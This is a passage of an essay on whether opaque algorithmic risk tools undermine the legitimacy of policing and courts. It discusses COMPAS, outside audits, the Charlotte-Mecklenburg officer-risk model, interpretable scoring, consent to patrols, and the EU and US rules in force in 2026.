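People's stated views of algorithms may also be a poor guide to their behaviour. In late 2022, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 1,019 people with experience in law or policing, who said they were sceptical of algorithms but still used their advice. When forecasting future offences, they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. In a sentencing decision, they gave it as much weight as a judge's advice, but less than a prosecutor's or an experienced probation officer's. Members of the public might behave differently,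 and the experiments compared sources of advice without testing whether open tools were treated differently from secret ones. Still, the feedback loop works only if distrust changes behaviour, and here it barely did. A direct test of the opacity claim would keep the tool and its results the same, vary only what people could find out about it, and measure their willingness to report a crime or give evidence.

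### Four accounts of normative legitimacy

On most theories, normative legitimacy does not depend on any of these surveys. Purves and Davis try to show that trustworthiness matters on each of four theories, without defending any one of them.

**The constitutive account.** Being trustworthy may be part of having legitimate authority. A police department or court has a claim to coerce people partly because it is competent and is designed to respond to their dependence on it. As either quality declines, the claim weakens, and beyond some point it disappears.

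Stated this way, the account does not cover a secret tool that is fair and accurate, because such a tool mainly damages rich trustworthiness and the definition leaves out the condition about evidence. Purves and Davis do not discuss this gap, but they partly close it when they return to the teacher example. They write that a teacher who has no inclination to show students that the grading is competent and impartial has a weaker claim to be a legitimate evaluator. This brings evidence back in, but only as an inclination to provide it. A court that published everything it had about a model nobody can interpret would have that inclination, but it still could not fully show how it reached its decisions.

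We could better repair the argument by noting that people count on courts to give reasons as well as reach correct results. If giving reasons is part of a judge's job, a judge who cannot explain a sentence does that part badly, so opacity directly damages competence. This works less well for police patrols, since few residents expect an explanation each time a police car drives down their street.

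**The social contract.** Contract theories ground authority in the agreement or acceptance of the people subject to it. Purves and Davis draw on Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a government would distrust each other so much that it would be rational to submit to a sovereign "trusted to judge between man and man". They follow the legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent in taking this to mean that the judge must be trustworthy. They argue that rational people would never give power to a state that was incompetent or unresponsive to their dependence on it, and that a state's trustworthiness depends heavily on how trustworthy its police and courts are.

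Evidence fits more naturally here than in the constitutive account, because people deciding whether to hand over power have to rely on what they can find out. But Hobbes's argument is hard to use against secret risk scores. His alternative to the sovereign is a war of all against all, and almost anyone would choose a court with a secret risk score over that. For a contract argument to condemn the score, the parties must be choosing between courts that use secret tools and courts that do not. The argument also needs a reason why they would insist on evidence about each tool when they could settle for a court that is reliable on the whole.

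The philosopher N. P. Adams argues that some institutions have morally mandatory aims, and that their legitimacy depends on how well they achieve those aims compared with the feasible alternatives. A mid-nineteenth-century hospital could be legitimate without an effective cancer treatment, but a hospital with the same equipment would be illegitimate today because much better ones are possible. Purves and Davis apply this to the police, arguing that algorithms erode trust, distrust reduces cooperation, and lower cooperation makes the police worse at protecting people, so other ways of preventing crime look better in comparison.

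Those steps are the same disputed factual claims that make up the feedback loop. So although this is a theory of normative legitimacy, the conclusion depends on the evidence from surveys and trials.

The comparison can also favor opaque tools. Morin-Martel describes a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of 758,027 bail cases in New York City. They trained a program on some of the cases and compared its choices with the judges' decisions in cases not used for training. They estimated that the program could have cut crime by 14.4 to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail rate by 18.5 to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. At the upper estimate for the jail rate, it would have jailed about 41 percent fewer Black and Hispanic defendants. The program was too complex for people to interpret, and it outperformed a simpler statistical model. These figures are estimates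 from past cases, and nobody can observe what the defendants whom judges jailed would have done if released. But if the gains are real, a court that refuses such a program begins to resemble the nineteenth-century hospital.

Purves and Davis could answer that distrust would cancel out the gains. They would then need to know how large the effect of distrust is, which they cannot learn from the existing experiments. The comparative account does give them a good argument against trade secrets, because the same program with its method disclosed is usually a feasible alternative. Disclosing the method would not make the program less accurate, though simplifying the program sometimes would.

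On the **public reason** view, state coercion is legitimate only if officials can justify it to the people affected, in terms that any reasonable person could accept. Reuben Binns has applied this requirement to algorithms, arguing that officials must be able to account for a system's outputs by standards of evidence and value "which are acceptable to all reasonable people". A judge who relies on a score but can't say what produced it seems to fail this requirement.

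Opacity threatens legitimacy most directly here, but the argument doesn't depend on trust. Purves and Davis bring trust in by proposing, as a further constraint, that no reasonable person should have to accept a way of making decisions that makes an institution less trustworthy. The proposal is plausible, but anyone who accepts Binns's requirement can already object to the unexplained score.

The difficult question for public reason is what counts as accounting for an output. Judges rely on DNA tests that they could not carry out or fully explain, because other people have checked that the tests work. If reasonable people would accept the same justification for relying on a risk score, then a complex program could meet the standard if it had been well tested, but a formula that a company keeps secret would not, even if it were simple.

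### The trustworthy institution that nobody trusts

In a footnote, Purves and Davis accept that an institution could be trustworthy and still be illegitimate, because citizens do not trust it "for whatever reason". This makes sense if legitimacy is understood descriptively, as a matter of what people believe, since false beliefs can then destroy it as easily as true ones.

The footnote's claim is much harder to accept in the normative sense. Many white Southerners distrusted the federal courts that ordered school desegregation in the 1950s, but it would be strange to conclude that the courts for that reason had less right to give the orders. The constitutive account avoids this conclusion, because a court that is competent and responsive, and that gives people adequate reason to believe so, keeps its authority even if some of them refuse to believe it. The comparative account does not, since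 stubborn distrust could make even an excellent police department ineffective. The footnote's claim therefore holds on only some of the paper's theories.

The feedback loop also makes the case unstable. If distrust keeps witnesses away for long enough, the department becomes less competent and so is no longer fully trustworthy.

### Other routes from opacity to legitimacy

Morin-Martel starts from the same definition of trustworthiness by Karen Jones but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that an accurate algorithm could make judges more trustworthy even if nobody can interpret it. The article does not cite Purves and Davis. It proposes a program that alerts judges only when they are about to release a very high-risk defendant or detain a very low-risk one. The judge still decides, after hearing both sides. Morin-Martel argues that the program would make judges more competent, because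 people are bad at weighing statistics against vivid impressions. In the New York data, judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. Morin-Martel also argues that the program would make judges richly trustworthy, because using it amounts to admitting the limits of their own judgment, much as an eye surgeon does by relying on precise instruments.

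That last step uses a different part of Jones's idea, honesty about one's own limits, which a judge shows by accepting help. Purves and Davis want people to have adequate reason to believe that the help is good. A defendant may appreciate the judge's humility and still know nothing about the program. Morin-Martel answers that courts should keep auditing the program's accuracy and make the results known. He also sees strong ethical reasons against public use of programs like COMPAS, whose owners do not share their data. The disagreement is therefore about models that can be tested but are too complex to interpret.

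Two other philosophers connect explanation to legitimate institutions without relying on trust. Kate Vredenburgh, in "The Right to Explanation" (2022), argues that people need to understand the rules institutions apply to them so that they can plan their lives and contest mistakes. Loomis had this complaint whether or not he trusted the court. Seth Lazar, in "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation" (2024), argues that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that officials are using it properly. Lazar holds that officials owe explanations to the public as a whole and not only to the defendant. His view makes evidence of proper use a condition of legitimacy in its own right, which the constitutive account did not do. A secret tool would violate that condition even if nobody's trust had fallen.

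## What would make these tools acceptable

If officials owe the public evidence that they are using a tool properly, someone has to produce it. At the end of *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Purves and Davis briefly propose regular outside audits, limits on the trade secrecy that blocks such audits, and algorithms that themselves show people that the police are responsive. They call these proposals "at best, steps in the right direction".

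### Outside audits

In an algorithmic audit, an independent outside party examines an algorithm and its results. Purves and Davis want agencies to commission audits regularly and legislators to make them a condition of using the algorithm. The auditors would read the source code and check the recommendations.

Some evidence suggests that outside checks find problems insiders miss. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that police in England and Wales use to manage registered sex offenders. Officers rate 11 factors and combine the ratings with a statistical score. An independent national evaluation found that police forces were carrying out the assessments inconsistently, which internal monitoring had not detected. Reading the code could not have revealed this, so a useful audit has to cover how officials use a tool as well as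 how it calculates.

An auditor also has to choose what to measure. Suppose a tool sorts people into two bands, and in every racial group 70 percent of the high band and 20 percent of the low band go on to reoffend. The bands then mean the same thing for everyone. But if 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B reoffend, the tool must put 60 percent of A and 20 percent of B in the high band. The high band then wrongly includes 36 percent of the people in group A who never reoffend, but only about 9 percent of those in group B. As Kent and colleagues explain, no tool can equalise both the meaning of the scores and the error rates, except in special cases such as groups that reoffend at the same rate. A vendor could therefore publish only the test its product passes.

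Companies can also present a narrow audit as if it covered a whole product. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired a firm led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil to examine one part of its technology. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, the company then used the largely positive findings to suggest that its entire system had passed. Davis, Purves and their co-authors call such practices "accountability theater". They want the auditors' independence checked and the full report published without redactions.

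Purves and Davis are more encouraged by ShotSpotter, the gunshot-detection company that later became SoundThinking. It asked the Policing Project at New York University to examine whether its sensors might record bystanders' voices, and it adopted nearly all of the resulting recommendations. But the audit was about privacy and gave no evidence on how reliably the sensors detect gunshots.

### Trade secrets

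Purves and Davis offer two ways to stop vendors from blocking audits. Legislators could require every system to be open to outside auditors while leaving the vendor's other property rights alone. Or they could forbid police departments and courts from buying systems that outsiders cannot audit, which would give vendors a commercial reason to cooperate. The purchasing rule looks easier, because a city could put it in its next contract without changing intellectual property law. But police departments can often buy software without anyone else's approval, so a higher authority would have to impose the rule.

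Neither measure would have done much for Eric Loomis. Even if an auditor had examined COMPAS under a confidentiality agreement, Loomis would still have had no way to test his own score, so defendants need a separate right of access.

*Five Ethical Challenges* also suggests that auditing only a tool's inputs and outputs might avoid the dispute over source code. Auditors could then compare error rates, but they could not spot the compounding injustice that Hellman describes unless the vendor also disclosed the tool's factors and their weights.

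### The Charlotte-Mecklenburg model

Purves and Davis's example of an algorithm that could build trust comes from North Carolina, where researchers worked with the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department to predict which of its officers were at risk of a harmful incident. The department's existing system flagged officers who crossed fixed thresholds, such as three uses of force within 90 days, and a supervisor then decided whether the officer needed help. Carton, Helsby and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events*, point out that the thresholds were the same for an officer on the midnight shift in a high-crime area and one working mornings in the business district. Their replacement was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It used records including arrests, stops, complaints and training to predict which officers would have an adverse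 event in the next year.

Purves and Davis report that the model increased true positives by about 12 percent and cut false negatives by about 32 percent. The original paper is inconsistent about the second figure. In the abstract it is a drop in false positives (officers wrongly flagged), but in the introduction it is a drop in the false negative rate (the share of at-risk officers the system missed). Cutting false negatives would do more to protect the public than cutting false positives, which would mainly spare officers needless training.

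The abstract is more likely to be right. Every officer who goes on to have an incident is either flagged or missed, so the introduction's two figures can both be true only if the old system already flagged about 73 percent of these officers. But *Early Intervention Systems*, another paper on the project, reports a preliminary 75 percent increase in true positives and 20 percent fewer false positives. If the old system had flagged 73 percent, that increase would mean flagging more than 100 percent. The tests in the two papers may have covered different periods, so this is not conclusive.

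The example has other weaknesses. The model learned from the department's own internal affairs rulings, so if investigators wrongly cleared officers, it learned to treat those cases as harmless. Its "adverse events" also include preventable car accidents and injuries. Carton and colleagues tested the predictions against past records, so they couldn't determine whether flagging an officer prevented anything.

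They also count the model's complexity as an advantage, because officers can easily game a simple threshold by not reporting an incident. This complexity makes the model somewhat opaque by Purves and Davis's definition, although the researchers showed which factors mattered most. The department's willingness to look for trouble among its own officers is still a meaningful signal, and it would be stronger if residents could find out what happened after the model flagged an officer.

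### When openness does harm

Some philosophers doubt that more transparency produces more trust. In the 2002 lectures published as *A Question of Trust*, Onora O'Neill argued that disclosure removes secrecy but does much less to prevent deception. People who expect the public to read everything they write may become evasive, and releasing large amounts of information that nobody can assess does little to help the public decide whom to trust.

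C. Thi Nguyen's "Transparency Is Surveillance" (2022) argues that transparency can undermine expertise. Experts often act on reasons that outsiders can't follow. If they must justify themselves to outsiders, they may invent more acceptable reasons, or stop doing anything they can't easily explain. Nguyen accepts that transparency also exposes corruption and bias, so he thinks there is a trade-off.

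Scrutiny may change how the people around a program behave, though not how the program calculates. Developers might drop a useful factor because it would look bad in a newspaper. An experienced probation officer might stop acting on hunches that are usually right. Disclosure can also help people game the system, and Kent and colleagues think police may have legitimate reasons to withhold the exact criteria for a high-risk rating. This problem is more serious when a tool relies on interview answers, which a defendant who knows the formula can shade, than when it relies on past convictions, which the defendant can't change.

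O'Neill's and Nguyen's arguments do little to justify keeping COMPAS secret, since Northpointe was protecting a product rather than the judgment of experienced officials. The arguments do favor audits over publishing everything, because auditors can follow technical reasons that most of the public cannot. The public then has to trust the auditors, so it matters who chooses and pays them.

### Readable models and after-the-fact explanations

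The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for bail hearings developed by the foundation now called Arnold Ventures, avoids much of this difficulty because anyone can work out the score by hand. It uses nine factors, and the points are public. For the risk of missing court, they are:

- 1 point for having another charge pending
- 1 point for any previous conviction
- 2 points for one missed court date in the past two years, or 4 for two or more
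- 1 point for a missed court date longer ago than that

The tool then converts the total, from 0 to 7, to a six-point scale. A defendant with a pending charge, an old conviction and one recent missed date gets 4 points, and can see that 2 of them come from the missed date. If the court record is wrong about that date, the defendant knows that the error added 2 points.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can understand directly, not on complex models with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case would make the complex model unnecessary. One that matches it 90 percent of the time is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin's alternative predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or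 three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Florida, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. People can easily object that it counts every 19-year-old man as a future offender, but they can do so only because they can read the rule.

After-the-fact explanations still have uses. One kind shows a defendant what would have changed the result, for example that two fewer arrests would have lowered the score to medium. This can expose an error in the record without revealing any code. But several changes might each have lowered the score, and whoever writes the explanation can choose the least embarrassing one to report.

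Simple models are not always as accurate as complex ones, as the New York bail study showed, so a court that insists on a readable model may lose some accuracy. But complex models also take work to maintain. Kent and colleagues report that police in Durham, England, began using a random forest called HART in 2018 to predict reoffending. They dropped it in 2021, apparently because of the effort needed to keep refining it to satisfy ethical and legal oversight.

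### What judges do with a score

Nobody can learn from a readable formula how a judge used the result. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges from four courts between July 2022 and July 2023 and watched hearings in one of the courts. The tools in all four were fairly conventional statistical models whose developers had chosen the inputs in advance, so opaque machine learning can't explain the judges' behavior.

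One judge described going straight to the score when there was no time to read the file. Another, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, overrode a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack and a low score for someone with a high-capacity gun magazine. Judge Hall admitted sometimes using the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". Judges feared news stories about people they had released, but faced no similar pressure over people they had detained needlessly. They cited the score when it gave them political cover and otherwise announced their decision "despite" it.

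Some of these overrides were probably sensible, including the one for the 62-year-old. But an outsider can't easily distinguish a considered override from a convenient one, even when the whole formula is public. Courts could help by recording the score, the decision and the judge's reasons in every case, and by publishing how often each judge departs from the score in either direction. Nguyen's worry applies to the written reasons, which judges might tailor to their audience, but it would be harder for them to make the totals look better than they are.

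### Consent

Even an open and accurate system may be unfair to the people it affects. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, Purves considers the argument that sending more patrols to Black neighborhoods is fair because their residents suffer more crime and so gain most when it falls. On this view, a burden is not unfair if the people who bear it gain more than they lose.

Purves answers with a case from the philosopher Jonathan Parry. An attacker is sawing through an elevator cable to kill the person inside. A passer-by could shoot the attacker, but the person inside is a committed pacifist and refuses to be saved that way. Parry thinks it would be wrong to shoot, because people can refuse to let benefits to themselves count as reasons for harming others. In a second version, five people are in the elevator and four refuse. The passer-by may shoot to save the fifth, but may not count the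 other four lives as reasons to shoot.

Purves thinks policing works the same way. Patrols expose innocent residents to mistaken searches, arrests and sometimes violence. If other residents have validly refused police protection, its benefits to those residents can't justify the risks. He concludes that police attention "must be welcome to be fair".

Purves's argument rules out more programs when more people refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program brings one unit of benefit to each of 1,000 residents and imposes 700 units of harm on innocent people. The benefits still outweigh the harm if 200 residents refuse, because 800 units remain, but not if 400 refuse, because only 600 remain. In a Gallup poll cited in *Five Ethical Challenges*, 61 percent of Black Americans wanted the police presence in their area to stay the same and 19 percent wanted more, which leaves about a fifth.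 If refusals were that rare, the argument would mostly rule out programs whose benefits barely exceeded their harms. But the poll asked about police presence in general, and Purves knew of no survey about predictive policing.

A refusal must also be reasonable to count. Purves says that many Black Americans have good reasons to refuse: they get less than a fair share of the benefits of social cooperation, which weakens their duty to go along with the police; past and present policing gives them grounds for distrust; and parents have a duty to protect their children from police violence. The last reason can also favor going along with the police, because parents have a duty to protect their children from crime too.

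Opacity makes consent harder to get, since residents can't sensibly agree to a program that nobody can explain to them. The consent condition is hard to apply to courts, because nobody expects defendants to consent to their sentences.

Where consent is doubtful, Purves prefers responses that don't involve patrols, provided they deter crime about as well. Police can look for what attracts offenders to a place, such as broken street lighting, and get someone to fix it. Risk Terrain Modeling, which forecasts crime from the features of places, suits this approach better than PredPol, which only shows police where to go. But it can still use biased police data. One New Jersey project used drug arrests and the addresses of known gang members.

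### The 2023 framework

Purves and Jenkins (2023), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management*, turn these ideas into advice for developers, police departments and community groups. They hold that legitimate policing must respect constitutional rights, be reasonably competent, cause harm only in proportion to its aims, enforce the law equally and promote public trust. Among their recommendations, departments should:

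- plan how to test a system at the same time as they introduce it;
- measure its effect on public trust, and change the system or its use if public approval falls;
- set priorities with residents before choosing technology;
- create citizen committees "with real capabilities for oversight";
- consider other methods if the system would do irreparable damage to trust.

*Five Ethical Challenges* had noted that officials can ignore an advisory council, and the point about committees responds to this weakness. The earlier paper also mentions a tougher option, requiring elected officials to approve new technology in advance. Purves and Jenkins recommend neither this nor a moratorium, because they are writing for departments that can already choose for themselves. They do say that if departments and developers can't meet the standards, using these systems may not be ethically acceptable at all.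 They also admit that the strongest critics of the police may refuse to sit on a committee, and they have no quick solution to this.

Measuring trust fills a gap in the 2022 argument, which relied on general polls. But approval ratings measure whether people trust a department, not whether it deserves their trust. A department could raise its ratings with good publicity or lower them by disclosing a fault.

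The advice on testing is less convincing. Purves and Jenkins say that a randomized trial would be an experiment on a community and would not pass ethical review, but researchers have run such trials in Los Angeles and Philadelphia. As an indirect substitute, Purves and Jenkins suggest building on established findings, such as that patrols deter crime best when officers stay for about 10 to 15 minutes. Using these findings could improve patrols, but it would not show that the software sends them to the right places.

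### The rules in late 2026

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It makes an exception for systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban covers predictions about people, so it does not apply to a map like PredPol's. A tool like COMPAS, which relies heavily on criminal records, would probably be classified as high-risk rather than banned.

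The European Union will require documentation, human oversight and accuracy testing for high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the change took effect. According to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, the rules for the list of uses that includes policing and courts will now apply from 2 December 2027. Most developers of police systems will then certify their own compliance, and police will register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. People affected by a high-risk system's output will be able to ask for an explanation of its role in the decision.

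In April 2025, the White House budget office issued rules for "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and offer human review where appropriate. The rules cover crime forecasting and risk scores, but they bind only federal agencies, and local police and state courts use most of the tools that Purves and Davis discuss.

State law has gone further on access. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered a murder defendant's request for the source code of a DNA-matching program. *Five Ethical Challenges* describes the result as a right to inspect and understand such software, but defendants must first show a particular need, and they receive the code under a confidentiality order. The case also concerned trial evidence, not sentencing scores. A 2019 Idaho law comes closest to what Purves and Davis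 want. It opens the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection and testing, lets defendants see how their own scores were calculated, and stops vendors from using trade secrecy to resist disclosure in criminal cases. But it covers only pretrial tools, so it would not have helped someone like Loomis at sentencing.

| Rule | Outside audit | Access to the method | Explanation of how officials used the result | A say for residents |
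|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Partly: regulators can inspect, but most developers certify themselves | Regulators only | Yes, on request | No |
| US federal memorandum | No: the reviewer can come from inside the agency | No general right | Partly, through human review | Partly: agencies seek public feedback where appropriate |
| *State v. Pickett* | Only by the defence's experts | Yes, if the defendant shows a need | No | No |
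| Idaho law | Yes: anyone may test the tool | Yes | Partly: policies on use are public | No |

Residents have the least say under all of these rules, though some cities give them more. Oakland has required its city council to approve police surveillance technology since 2018, and it later banned predictive policing. A council vote still falls short of the consent Purves has in mind, because everyone else can outvote the people in the most heavily patrolled neighborhoods.
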